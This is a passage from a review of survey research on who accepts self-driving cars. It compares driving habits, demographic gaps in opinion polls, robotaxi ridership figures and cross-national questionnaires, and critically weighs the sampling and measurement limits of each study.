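Nazari and colleagues estimated their three outcomes together because people's mileage may affect their concern about safety, and both may affect their acceptance. People may also differ in ways that the survey did not measure but that influence all three. Suppose, for example, that people with a certain lifestyle drive a lot and also dislike new technology. A model of acceptance alone would then attribute some of the effect of lifestyle to mileage. In simplified form, the three equations are:

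log(mileage) = personal traits + e₁

concern = personal traits + a × log(mileage) + e₂

acceptance = personal traits + b × log(mileage) + c × concern + e₃

The e terms stand for everything the survey did not measure. Fitting the equations separately assumes that a person's three e terms are unrelated. Fitting the equations together lets the researchers estimate the correlations between these terms, which ranged from 0.25 to 0.53.

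| Effect | Estimated together | Estimated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Mileage on concern (a) | −0.171 | −0.170 |
| Mileage on acceptance (b) | −0.233 | −0.230 |
| Concern on acceptance (c) | −0.661 | −0.392 |

Estimating the equations together made the estimated effect of concern much larger but hardly changed that of mileage. At the same level of concern, people who drove more were less willing to consider buying a self-driving vehicle. Doubling a person's mileage would raise the chance of strongly disagreeing that they would consider buying one by about 5 percentage points and lower the chance of strongly agreeing by about 3.

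Driving more had a direct effect of −0.23 on acceptance, but people who drove more were also less concerned about safety, which made them more accepting. This indirect effect is about +0.11 (−0.171 × −0.661), so the total effect of mileage is −0.12, about half the direct effect. High-mileage drivers in California were therefore less interested for some reason other than safety concerns. They may have preferred to drive themselves, but the survey did not measure this.

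These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Separating the effect of mileage from unmeasured causes requires variables that affect how much people drive but do not otherwise affect acceptance. Nazari and colleagues left education and daily parking costs out of the acceptance equation because their coefficients were not significant. If either has even a modest direct effect on acceptance, the other estimates could be wrong. The model also leaves out age, which could plausibly affect both mileage and acceptance.

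### Time, experience and crashes

The abstract of the study by Haboucha and colleagues describes likely early adopters as people who spend more time in vehicles, although Nazari and colleagues write that this study also found that people who drive more are less accepting. Shiftan's slides give a travel-time coefficient of 0.00761. If the unit is a minute, an extra half-hour would multiply the odds of choosing a self-driving option by about 1.26. The slides also give a positive coefficient for kilometres driven per year (0.068), apparently for the self-driving options, so the difference between measuring time and measuring distance probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement with the Californian survey.

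Other surveys also contradict the Californian result. Bansal and colleagues surveyed 347 people in Austin, Texas, and found that those with higher annual mileage were willing to pay more for automation. Park and colleagues cite a study by Shabanpour and co-authors in which daily car commuters were more interested in self-driving cars and willing to pay more for them. But Zmud and Sener found car users more hesitant than people who used other transport. Golbabaei and colleagues also cite a survey in which people who drive for a living, such as lorry and taxi drivers, were more positive than most.

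In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, expectation scores varied much more with years of driving experience than with driving frequency. People with up to 12 years' experience averaged 4.94, those with more than 12 but less than 45 years averaged 3.89, and those with more than 45 years averaged 2.79. Years of experience accounted for about 12% of the variance, compared with less than 1% for driving frequency. But anyone who has driven for more than 45 years is at least about 60, so the result may largely repeat the age difference in the same survey. To separate experience from age, researchers would need to compare people of the same age who learned to drive at different times.

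The findings on crashes are more consistent. In Austin, people who had been in crashes were more likely to see self-driving cars as a safer alternative. Park and colleagues cite one study in which people who had been in accidents were more accepting of self-driving cars, and another in which people with experience of speeding or accidents trusted them more. A crash may make people doubt human drivers, but people who crash may also differ from others in age, mileage or willingness to take risks.

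People who cannot drive have a different reason to want self-driving cars. Golbabaei and colleagues cite studies in which disabled people intended more strongly to use them, which agrees with what Sener and colleagues found in Texas. Not having a car is a less direct measure of the same need. In Puget Sound, people in households without a vehicle were more interested in sharing a self-driving car (0.409) than those in households with two or more, but not more interested in owning one. Surveys restricted to drivers, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, leave out many of the people with the most to gain.

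### Different meanings of "driving habits"

The studies disagree partly because they measured different habits and related them to different outcomes.

| Survey | Driving habit | Outcome | People with more of the habit were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazari and colleagues | Miles in the past year | Considering a purchase | Less favourable |
| Bansal and colleagues | Miles per year | Willingness to pay | More favourable |
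| Haboucha and colleagues | Time in vehicles | Choice of car for commuting | More favourable |
| Zhang and colleagues | Driving almost every day | Expectations | Slightly more favourable |
| Zhang and colleagues | Years of driving | Expectations | Much less favourable |
| Rödel and co-authors | Driving frequency | Preference for assisted driving | Less favourable |

The choice of measure cannot explain every conflict, since the Austin and California surveys both used annual mileage. But it can change who counts as a frequent driver. Someone who drives ten miles through a city in an hour spends as much time in the car as someone who drives fifty miles on an open road in the same time. A retired person who has driven for fifty years but now drives only once a week is an experienced driver but not a frequent one.

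Two surveys that reach opposite conclusions about "frequent drivers" may be describing different kinds of drivers. Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by measuring several habits in the same survey. *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a survey of young adults, separately measures driving frequency, collisions in the past three years and driving style, with 43 questions on driving style.

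## Opinion polls and the people who ride in robotaxis

Most people in Britain and the United States say they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. Younger people, men and graduates are more willing to ride in one, much as in the academic surveys, and so are people in big cities. There is little sign that these gaps have closed as robotaxis have spread. Very few people have ridden in a robotaxi, and those riders tend to come from the same groups.

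### Where opinion stood in 2026

In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. In January of that year, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether "fully driverless cars (vehicles with no human driver on board)" should be allowed on the country's roads; 20% were in favour and 62% against. Asked how willing they would be to ride in one as a passenger if the cars were allowed, about 23% were willing and 68% unwilling, including 43% who chose the most unwilling answer.

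Britons are somewhat more open to driverless vehicles when asked about a particular trip. In April 2026, Opinium, another polling company, found that 28% would be likely to take a driverless vehicle to a medical appointment, and 28% to an airport.

American opinion is similar. In *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 71% not too or not at all comfortable. In May, 61% of respondents to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) thought riding in a car driven by an average person was safer than riding in a driverless car, and 11% thought the opposite. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more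 accountability from the companies.

The pollster Liaison Strategies surveyed 1,000 Toronto residents in November 2026, the month after Waymo began testing there. Wilson (2026), in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*, reports that 64% supported tests with a human driver on board, but only 36% supported paid rides without one. If a Waymo and a car with a driver both cost $20 and arrived at the same time, 15% would take the Waymo and 71% the car with a driver.

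### Gaps by age, gender, education and place

The table gives American and Canadian breakdowns. The 2021 figures come from the Pew Research Center and from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions and Attitudes Towards Automated Vehicles, United States, 2021* (2023). The 2024 figures come from YouGov and the 2025 figures from the Marist Poll.

| Poll | Answer counted | Men | Women | Younger | Older |
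|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2021 | Would want to ride in a driverless vehicle | 46% | 27% | 47% (under 50) | 25% (50 and over) |
| AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2021 | Most comfortable owning a Level 4 or 5 car | 36% | 27% | 42% (25–39) | 18% (65 and over) |
| YouGov, 2024 | Has ridden in one or would be willing to | 49% | 31% | 58% (under 45) | 25% (45 and over) |
| Marist Poll, 2025 | Likely or very likely to try a self-driving taxi | 58% | 31% | – | – |
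| Wilson, Toronto, 2026 | Supports allowing paid driverless rides | – | – | 47% (18–34) | 22% (65 and over) |

The gender gap in the Marist Poll is 27 points. With equal numbers of men and women, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27, which means gender accounts for 7% of the variance in answers. Guessing people's answers from their gender would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 56% for guessing "not likely" for everyone. Gender predicts answers better here than in the academic surveys of willingness, where the gaps correspond to correlations of 0.06 to 0.12.

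The size of the gap between men and women depends on the question. In 2021, Pew asked whether people would want to ride in a driverless vehicle if they had the opportunity, and 46% of men and 27% of women said they would. The AAA Foundation, a research charity set up by the motoring organisation, asked that year which level of automation people would be most comfortable owning "within the next couple of years", and 36% of men and 27% of women chose a highly automated vehicle.

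In the Pew survey, the gender gap was wider among younger adults. Among men under 50, 59% wanted to ride in a driverless vehicle, compared with about a third or less of women under 50, older men and older women. This fits the German finding that the gender gap in anxiety narrows with age.

Acceptance declines with age mostly after about 40. In the Marist Poll, 13% of people aged 18 to 29 and 17% of those aged 30 to 44 were "not likely at all" to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 36% of those aged 45 to 59 and 51% of those 60 and over. Similarly, in the AAA Foundation's figures, the share most comfortable with Level 4 or 5 was 38% at ages 16 to 18, 39% at 19 to 24 and 42% at 25 to 39, then fell to 28% at 40 to 64. Surveys of mostly younger adults can therefore miss the decline.

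The education gap is wider in polls than the previous section's surveys suggest. About half of Americans with a postgraduate degree told Pew they would like to ride in a driverless car, compared with three in ten of those with no education beyond high school. This compares the two ends of the educational scale and does not adjust for age, income or where people live.

Where people live makes about as much difference as gender. In YouGov's 2024 poll, 50% of people in cities had ridden in a driverless car or were willing to, compared with 35% in suburbs and 27% in rural areas. In the Marist Poll, 31% of residents of big cities were "very likely" to try a self-driving taxi, compared with no more than 14% of people in any other type of area.

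### How polls differ from academic surveys

The best polls have more representative samples than most academic surveys. The AAA Foundation uses a panel recruited through random telephone numbers and addresses, whose operators give a device or internet access to households that lack them. The Foundation's 2025 sample included 674 drivers aged 60 and over, compared with only 35 in the American survey by Greenwood and Baldwin.

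Other polls have weaker samples. YouGov's American respondents volunteer to join its panel, and the company then weights their answers by age, gender, education and voting, among other things. Weighting can correct for having too few older people, but the results will still be skewed if the older people who join dislike technology less than other people their age. Liaison Strategies dialled random numbers in Toronto and played recorded questions, so its sample includes only people willing to answer a recording.

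Polls are worse than academic surveys at explaining the gaps between groups. Pollsters usually ask one question about each subject, whereas researchers like Charness and colleagues combine several, so their scores depend less on the wording of any one question. Pollsters also publish mostly raw differences. City residents, for example, may be keener on driverless cars partly because they are younger, but a table of percentages by place doesn't show how much of the gap is due to age. In YouGov's 2024 poll, the gap between people under 45 and older people was 33 points. If the share of under-45s were 15 percentage points higher in cities than in rural areas, age would account for about 5 points of the 23-point gap between city and rural residents.

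### Whether the gaps have changed

AAA has asked American drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Automotive Fleet published the results by gender for the first survey and the early 2017 survey, Fortune (2018) for late 2017, techyes for April 2018 and Axios for 2019.

| Survey | Women afraid | Men afraid | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 81% | 67% | 14 |
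| Early 2017 | 85% | 69% | 16 |
| Late 2017 | 73% | 52% | 21 |
| April 2018 | 83% | 63% | 20 |
| 2019 | 79% | 62% | 17 |

These gender gaps are too uncertain to show a trend. AAA's 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book. With samples of that size, each gap would be uncertain by about 8 points either way. The reports also use both "self-driving" and "fully self-driving", so the survey question may have changed slightly.

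Between early and late 2017, fear of self-driving cars fell by 12 percentage points among women and 17 among men, then rose by 10 and 11 points by April 2018. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) gives the overall rise as 63% to 73%. Men and women evidently reacted to much the same events, and within a few months the level of fear in each group changed by more than half the usual difference between them.

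AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) provides better evidence for the years in which robotaxis spread. Each year, the foundation showed about 2,000 drivers a video about the levels of automation and asked them the same question. They were to say which level they "would be most comfortable with" if cost were no barrier and they could own such a car in the next couple of years. Men, younger drivers and graduates preferred higher levels throughout, and no demographic group's preferences changed significantly over the seven years.

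The share who trusted Level 4 and Level 5 cars to avoid a crash fell significantly among men and among drivers with a bachelor's degree. Both groups tend to favour high levels of automation, so their loss of confidence may have narrowed the gaps in trust. But the foundation tested each group's trend separately, and trust could have fallen by nearly as much among women without the change being statistically significant. A direct test of the difference between men's and women's trends would be more convincing.

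The foundation also surveyed a non-representative sample of 316 drivers twice, first in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Going by its figures, only about 42% chose the same level both times. Gender does not change in five years, and education rarely does after early adulthood, so neither can explain most of these switches. The foundation describes a movement towards moderate levels. Some of this is inevitable, because people who start at the top or bottom of a scale can only move inwards. But the overall share choosing Level 4 or 5 also fell from 34% to 25%, while the share choosing Level 2 rose from 24% to 32%.

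Pew's repeated polls are harder to use because the question changed. *Opinions toward driverless vehicles split in Pew survey*, in The Day, reports that 44% of Americans said in 2017 that they would ride in a self-driving vehicle. In 2021 the figure was 37%, but Pew had changed the wording and warns against comparing the two. In both polls, younger people, men and graduates were more open to riding. In 2026 Pew asked about comfort instead of willingness to ride.

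YouGov reported that 35% of Americans were enthusiastic about driverless cars in late 2024. In March 2025, 26% were enthusiastic when YouGov asked "How enthusiastic are you, if at all, about the development of driverless cars?" (*Driverless Cars*, 2025). The 35% figure may be slightly wrong, because YouGov also reported 41% for men and 22% for women, which would average about 32%.

### Who has ridden in a self-driving car

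The most detailed figures on riders come from *America meets the self-driving car*, for which Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. About 7% of them, or roughly 600 people, had ridden in an autonomous vehicle, which is enough to compare broad groups of riders.

| Group more likely to have ridden | Group less likely to have ridden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men, 10.2% | Women, 4.1% | 2.5 |
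| Aged 25–44, 12.8% | Aged 65 and over, 1.1% | 11.6 |
| Graduate degree, 18.1% | Some college or associate degree, 3.1% | 5.8 |
| Highest household income, 12.6% | Lowest household income, 3.4% | 3.7 |

If there are equal numbers of men and women, about seven in ten robotaxi riders are men. But 90% of men have not ridden in a robotaxi, and the correlation between gender and riding is only about 0.12.

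Some of these riders may not have been in a robotaxi. The question was "Have you ridden in an autonomous vehicle?", and someone who has been in a Tesla with its driver-assistance system on might say yes. Batur and Pendyala asked it only of people who said they had seen such a vehicle, according to an earlier version of their brief. That should remove some wrong answers, but not mistakes about driver assistance. Because so few people have ridden in an autonomous vehicle, even a small error rate has a large effect. If 3% of the people who had never ridden in one said they had, they would make up about two fifths of the reported riders.

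Figures from Los Angeles County give some reason for caution. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5% of the 1,280 residents surveyed by the University of Southern California (USC) between February and May 2026 had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the previous year. Waymos had been on the streets there for nearly two years, according to Daily Trojan's *USC finds new trends in Waymo data* (2026). Yet Pew found in February that 5% of all Americans had ridden in a driverless car, although most live nowhere near a service. The national questions cover any ride ever taken, including on holiday, which would explain part of the match, and mistaken answers may explain some of the rest.

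Younger people and graduates were also more likely to have used the service in Los Angeles, but only about 64 of the 1,280 respondents (5%) had used it, so the survey can't measure those gaps precisely.

The Los Angeles survey also suggests a reason women might choose a robotaxi over an Uber. Among women, 21% rated driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for ride-hailing with a driver. Among all respondents, the figures were 23% and 17%. If half the respondents were women, the gap between men and women was about 4 points for driverless cars and 8 for cars with drivers. The USC Schaeffer Center likewise reports a smaller gender gap for Waymo.

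Many women, though, are more concerned about the safety of autonomous vehicles than about harassment or assault by human drivers. InsideEVs reports a survey in which 56% of women in Waymo's service areas felt this way, as did 69% of women elsewhere.

### Why willingness and use differ

Taking a robotaxi is in one respect better evidence of acceptance than telling a pollster you would try one, because riders have accepted a real fare and waiting time when other transport was available. But people who have never ridden in one may not have had the chance. In late 2024, 37% of Americans told YouGov they would definitely or probably be interested in riding in a driverless car, and 3% had done so. Robotaxis operated in only a handful of cities, so lack of access could explain most of that difference.

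To ride in a robotaxi, someone has to live in or visit a service area, want a taxi, be able to pay for it and choose one without a driver. Modest differences between groups at each step multiply. Suppose people with graduate degrees were 1.8 times as likely as people with some college to be in a service area, 1.8 times as likely to use ride-hailing there, and 1.8 times as likely to pick a robotaxi when they did. They would then be 5.8 times as likely to have ridden in one, which is the ratio Batur and Pendyala found. The 1.8 figures are invented, but they show that a large gap in use can occur with a much smaller gap in willingness.

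Batur and Pendyala suggest that the gender gap in riding likely reflects wider differences in who uses ride-hailing. They link the income gap to fares and to companies' choice of richer urban markets. In Los Angeles, 28% of residents had used Uber or Lyft in the past year. A fairer comparison would look only at those people and compare, by gender and income, how many had also tried a robotaxi. This would separate reluctance to use driverless cars from lack of interest in ride-hailing.

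Price can also change who rides. In Toronto, making the Waymo $5 cheaper raised the share who would choose it from 15% to 27%, while the share choosing a human driver fell from 71% to nearly 60%. If younger or poorer people respond more to a discount, a cheap service will attract a different mix of passengers from an expensive one, even if nobody's opinion of the technology changes.

Company ride totals also include visitors, whom a survey of local residents misses. Companies may open a new city to selected riders first, as Waymo did in four American cities in February 2026, so the earliest passengers are likely to be unusually keen. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* uses emailed receipts to track 268 Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix who also took up Waymo. YipitData describes them as unusually heavy early adopters.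 Their total ride-hailing trips rose from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while those of other Uber customers in the same places fell. A survey that asks only whether someone has ever ridden in a robotaxi counts these heavy users the same as people who tried one once.

Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. They call experience the strongest predictor of comfort, though people who were already comfortable are also more likely to take a ride. Even if riding caused the whole 51-point difference, it could so far explain only about 3 points of the gender gap in opinion, because the share who have ridden is 6 points higher among men than among women (51% of 6 is about 3).

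## The same questionnaire in many countries

In surveys that use the same questionnaire in many countries, men and younger people are more favourable to self-driving cars in most countries. Women are more favourable than men in a few countries, and in several others age makes no clear difference. Opinion varies more between countries than by age or gender within any one country.

A shared questionnaire removes some of the reasons separate surveys disagree. Everyone answers about the same vehicle and researchers score the answers in the same way, so one team can't measure fear of robotaxis while another measures willingness to pay for motorway driving. If the samples are of similar size, a real difference is about equally easy to detect in every country. Results can still differ because of translation, because different kinds of people answer online surveys in different places, or because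 people in some countries are more inclined to agree with any statement.

### Seventeen countries, one description

L3Pilot was a European project that tested Level 3 cars. For its survey, 18,631 drivers in 17 countries answered an online questionnaire. *Profiling the Enthusiastic, Neutral, and Sceptical Users of Conditionally Automated Cars* (Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues, 2022) compared the answers by country. Drivers in the United States, China and most of the European countries answered from April to June 2019, and those in Spain and the remaining countries answered in March and April 2020.

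A German market research company ran the survey everywhere except Finland, where a local company questioned its own panel. The respondents were panel members who received money, vouchers or the chance to win prizes. Nordhoff and colleagues describe the samples as representative of each country in age, gender and income, but they excluded people who did not drive, and nobody in the samples was older than 69.

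Before giving their opinions, all respondents read the same description of a Level 3 car in their own language. According to the description, the car could drive itself only under limited conditions, such as on motorways or while parking. The driver could write e-mails or watch videos while it did so, but the car might ask them to take over at any time, for example near a construction site.

The researchers asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that they intended to use a Level 3 car and that they planned to buy one when it went on sale. They averaged the two answers to measure acceptance. They called people who averaged 4 or more Enthusiasts, those between 2.5 and 3.5 Neutrals, and those at 2 or below Sceptics. 42% were Enthusiasts, 42% Neutrals and 16% Sceptics. Because half of the score is about buying, someone who would happily use such a car but never buys new cars could be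 classed as Neutral.

### Age and gender in each country

The table gives the shares of Enthusiasts and Sceptics in each country, and the rank correlations of intention with being male and with age. Rank correlations can be read like r, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Country | Enthusiasts | Sceptics | Being male | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 84% | 3% | −0.06 | 0.00 (n.s.) |
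| Turkey | 76% | 4% | −0.16 | 0.03 (n.s.) |
| Indonesia | 74% | 1% | 0.00 (n.s.) | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Brazil | 67% | 4% | 0.00 (n.s.) | −0.10 |
| China | 60% | 1% | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| South Africa | 57% | 7% | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Italy | 35% | 15% | 0.09 | −0.14 |
| Hungary | 35% | 14% | 0.07 | −0.05 (n.s.) |
| Spain | 32% | 17% | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| Russia | 32% | 13% | 0.04 (n.s.) | −0.11 |
| United Kingdom | 30% | 26% | 0.08 | −0.27 |
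| France | 28% | 28% | 0.08 | −0.27 |
| Japan | 28% | 19% | 0.14 | −0.02 (n.s.) |
| United States | 26% | 25% | 0.14 | −0.27 |
| Sweden | 23% | 29% | 0.15 | −0.33 |
| Germany | 18% | 30% | 0.08 | −0.24 |
| Finland | 13% | 40% | 0.09 | −0.07 |

In 11 countries, men had a stronger intention than women to use the cars. The reverse was true in China, India and Turkey. None of the differences is large. The widest gaps, in Sweden (men higher) and Turkey (women higher), correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.3.

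Younger people had a stronger intention in 11 countries, and older people did only in China. Age accounted for about 11% of the variance in intention in Sweden and about 7% in Britain, France and the United States, but almost none in Japan and India.

Chance cannot explain this variation. Each country had about 1,100 respondents, so if a correlation were the same everywhere, the 17 results would typically differ from it by about 0.03. The standard deviation of the correlations is about 0.085 for gender and about 0.125 for age. Some of the disagreement between single-country surveys therefore probably comes from real differences between the people surveyed in each place, and would remain even if every team had used the same questions and a large sample.

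The usual gender gap, with men keener than women, is missing mainly in countries where enthusiasm is high. Men were no keener than women in any of the five most enthusiastic countries, but they were keener in South Africa, the sixth. Across all 17 countries, a higher share of Enthusiasts went with a lower correlation with being male (r of about −0.78). If nearly everyone gives a high rating, there is little room for a gap between groups, which could eliminate men's lead but could not put women ahead.

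The choice of respondents might explain the reversal. The researchers surveyed only drivers, with roughly equal numbers of men and women in India and Turkey. In a country where far fewer women than men drive, the women who do may be unusually rich, urban or interested in cars. They could then be keener on self-driving cars than the men surveyed, even if women in the country as a whole are no keener than men. Similarly, only 9% of the respondents in India and China were over 55, and they may not be typical of people their age. Comparing drivers of similar income and education would help to test this explanation.

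### Country tells more than gender

Nordhoff and colleagues' figures show that people in lower-income countries were more enthusiastic. They acknowledge this in their discussion but write the opposite in their results section. The six countries with the highest shares of Enthusiasts are India, Turkey, Indonesia, Brazil, China and South Africa. The share then drops from 57% in South Africa to 35% in Italy and Hungary, which rank next.

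If each country counts equally, the country a person lives in accounts for about 19% of the variance in who is an Enthusiast. Guessing "Enthusiast" for everyone in the top six countries and "not an Enthusiast" for everyone else would be right about 72% of the time, compared with 58% for guessing "not an Enthusiast" for everyone. Knowing gender instead of country would not improve on the 58%, because only about 46% of men and 38% of women were Enthusiasts, so the best guess for both is "not an Enthusiast".

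Differences in the survey itself explain little of the spread. Most of the enthusiastic countries were in the 2020 round, but so were Spain and Japan, with about 30% Enthusiasts each, while China was in the 2019 round. The Finnish respondents were 50 years old on average, compared with 41 overall, but age was so weakly related to intention in Finland that the extra years would lower the average score by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

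### Two earlier surveys of online workers

Two older studies covered far more countries, but with less carefully chosen respondents. *Public opinion on automated driving* (Kyriakidis, Happee and de Winter, 2015) used 5,000 responses from 109 countries, collected over a few days in July 2014. The survey offered people $0.30 to answer 63 questions on CrowdFlower, a paid-task website like Mechanical Turk. About 69% were men, and the average age was 32.

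Age and gender were only weakly correlated with the answers. Men expected to enjoy fully automated driving slightly more than women did (a correlation of 0.04), would pay slightly more for it (0.10) and worried less about its safety (−0.15). Older respondents expected to enjoy it slightly less (−0.03), would pay slightly less (−0.09) and worried slightly more (0.07). Opinions still varied widely, with 22% unwilling to pay anything extra for full automation and 5% willing to pay more than $30,000.

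The shuttle survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, published in 2018, used the same website in April 2015. The researchers offered €0.20, received 10,000 completed questionnaires and discarded 2,245 of them, for example because people had answered too quickly or contradicted themselves. That left 7,755 respondents from 116 countries, again with an average age of 32 and 69% men.

The researchers combined 58 answers into a weighted sum that captured as much of the variation between people as possible. This sum, which they called general acceptance, accounted for 19.6% of the variation, compared with 6.0% for the next-best sum. The answers that had the most weight were about whether a driverless vehicle would be more useful or convenient than people's existing transport.

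They then correlated general acceptance with each trait in two ways, first across the whole sample and then within countries, averaging the results.

| Trait | Whole sample | Within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Being male | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Age | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Household income | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Difficulty of finding a parking space | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Use of public transport for shorter trips | 0.14 | 0.09 |

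Men were slightly more accepting than women in the whole sample, but men and women in the same country hardly differed. This is because the samples from poorer countries contained more men, and people in poorer countries were more accepting. Richer people were slightly more accepting than others in their country, but people in richer countries were less accepting, so the two income differences cancelled out in the whole sample.

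In the doctoral thesis *User Acceptance of Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, which includes this survey, Nordhoff (2020) calls sociodemographic traits weak predictors of acceptance. This is right for these samples, but they contained few older people, who differ most from the young in opinion polls. The L3Pilot samples had a better spread of ages, and in several of their countries age had a substantial effect.

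### With and without a human supervisor

The two surveys of online workers and the L3Pilot survey all miss people who don't take online surveys. In September 2019, interviewers for a European Commission survey visited 27,565 randomly selected people aged 15 and over at home in 28 countries. Kaszas and Roberts (2023) reanalysed the answers in *Comfort with varying levels of human supervision in self-driving cars*.

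Interviewers asked how comfortable people would be travelling in a fully automated vehicle with a human operator on board, then with an operator supervising remotely, and then with no human supervision. The researchers used a separate model for each question to estimate how strongly various traits were related to comfort. The table shows how many people were totally or fairly comfortable, and the odds ratios, which compare the odds of a more comfortable answer in one group with those in another. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

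| Supervision | Comfortable | Men relative to women | Aged 15–24 relative to 65 and over | Left education at 15 relative to 22 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the vehicle | 70% | 1.12 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Remote operator | 37% | 1.39 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| None | 22% | 1.73 | 1.76 | 0.76 |

The gender gap widens steadily as the human supervisor moves further away, from a Cohen's d of about 0.06 to about 0.30. The same people answered all three questions, so differences between samples cannot be the reason. Two surveys in the same country could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether gender matters because one described a vehicle with a staff member on board and the other described one without. Kaszas and Roberts suggest that this may explain some of the contradictions in earlier research.

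The age gap also widens, but mostly between the first question and the second. Education makes about the same difference throughout. The true age gap is probably larger than the table shows, because the models control for people's internet use and their comfort with sharing data, which may partly explain the gap.

The ranking of countries also changes with the question. Swedes, Danes and Finns were more comfortable than most other Europeans with an operator on board or supervising remotely. With no supervision, they were considerably less comfortable than people in eastern European countries such as Poland and Romania. Dutch respondents were among the most comfortable with an operator on board and among the least comfortable without supervision.

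### Income and dangerous roads

Several surveys found more acceptance in poorer countries than in richer ones, but the order of the richer countries is much less consistent. Schrauth, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Report on the findings of the population survey*, also asked about Level 3 cars. According to the L3Pilot researchers' summary of that survey, people in Sweden were among the most convinced of the benefits and the least concerned. Yet in the L3Pilot survey, Sweden had the third-lowest share of Enthusiasts. It may be premature to explain why one rich country is keener than another if the next survey could reverse their order.

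In the shuttle survey, Nordhoff and colleagues compared average acceptance scores across 43 countries with at least 25 respondents each. Acceptance was lower in countries with a higher national income per person (a correlation of −0.48) and higher in countries with more road deaths per inhabitant (0.56). Both factors could plausibly affect acceptance, since people who face dangerous roads and poor transport have more to gain from a better alternative, while people in rich countries may already be satisfied with how they travel.

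Income and road deaths are correlated (−0.58), so they are hard to separate. The published correlations imply that the link between road deaths and acceptance would still be about 0.39 with income held fixed, while the link between income and acceptance would shrink to about −0.23 with road deaths held fixed. This slightly favours road danger as the explanation. But acceptance was also lower in countries with more vehicles per person (−0.59), and the link with income disappears when vehicles per person are held fixed. With only 43 countries, some represented by a few dozen people, the data cannot show which of these factors matters.

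National income also predicts some answers much better than others. In the 2014 survey, Kyriakidis and colleagues found that people in richer countries were less comfortable with a car that had no steering wheel (−0.37), but they expected to enjoy fully automated driving about as much as people in poorer countries (−0.09). Willingness to pay was not clearly related to national income. People in poorer countries may still be more enthusiastic, though, since the same number of dollars is a larger share of their income.

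Among the poorer countries, hopes for safer roads could explain the enthusiasm in Turkey, where 76% of Enthusiasts expected Level 3 cars to reduce accidents. In India, 43% of Enthusiasts expected fewer accidents and 42% expected more, so safety was not the main reason for their enthusiasm unless many of them misread the question.

### Trust

Trust is a possible explanation, but these studies did not test it directly. A self-driving car collects data, and its passengers depend on the company that runs it and the authorities that approve it. Kyriakidis and colleagues found that people in poorer countries were far more comfortable with a car that sent data to insurance companies or tax authorities. The correlations with national income were −0.86 and −0.84, among the strongest in their study.

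Kaszas and Roberts found a related pattern among individuals. People who were comfortable sharing data were also more comfortable with self-driving cars. Their comfort depended more on their attitudes to sharing data with public authorities when an operator was on board, and more on their attitudes to sharing data with private companies when there was no supervision. This fits the idea that people accept a driverless car if they trust whoever is responsible for it. But being comfortable sharing data is not the same as trust, and some people may simply be relaxed about new technology.

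Trust in other people might have the opposite effect. A minority of Europeans were more comfortable with less supervision, and they were two to three times as common in Romania, Hungary and Poland as in the typical country. Kaszas and Roberts suggest that lower trust between people may be the reason, since a human operator does little to reassure someone who distrusts strangers. They did not measure trust, so this is a guess.

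### Unusual respondents and habits of agreeing

Online surveys may exaggerate the contrast between rich and poor countries, because where fewer adults are online, panel members are more likely to be young, urban and keen on technology. Respondents to the shuttle survey did report lower incomes in poorer countries, which is partly reassuring, but they could earn less than Germans and still be much better off than their neighbours.

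The European home interviews are a better check because they did not rely on people who had volunteered for online surveys. The L3Pilot researchers note that people in richer countries such as France and Germany were more likely to be uncomfortable without human supervision than people in Romania, Poland and Portugal, so online panels are not the only reason for the contrast between richer and poorer countries. But incomes vary much less within the European Union than between Finland and India, so panels could still account for part of the larger gap.

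Language is another problem for the shuttle survey, which was only in English. People in richer countries found the instructions clearer and finished faster. Those who struggled with the English may have misunderstood what the vehicle was, or agreed with statements without fully understanding them.

A general habit of agreeing would make a country look more accepting, because most of the acceptance questions were favourable statements to agree or disagree with. The L3Pilot survey contains a test of this. After reading the description, respondents answered five yes-or-no questions about what the cars could do. The right answer was "yes" to four and "no" to the fifth, about whether the cars could operate in all conditions. Enthusiasts were more likely than Sceptics to say yes to all five, so they did better on the first four and worse on the last. Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that Sceptics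 may be sceptical because they understand the cars' limits, but a habit of saying yes would produce the same pattern.

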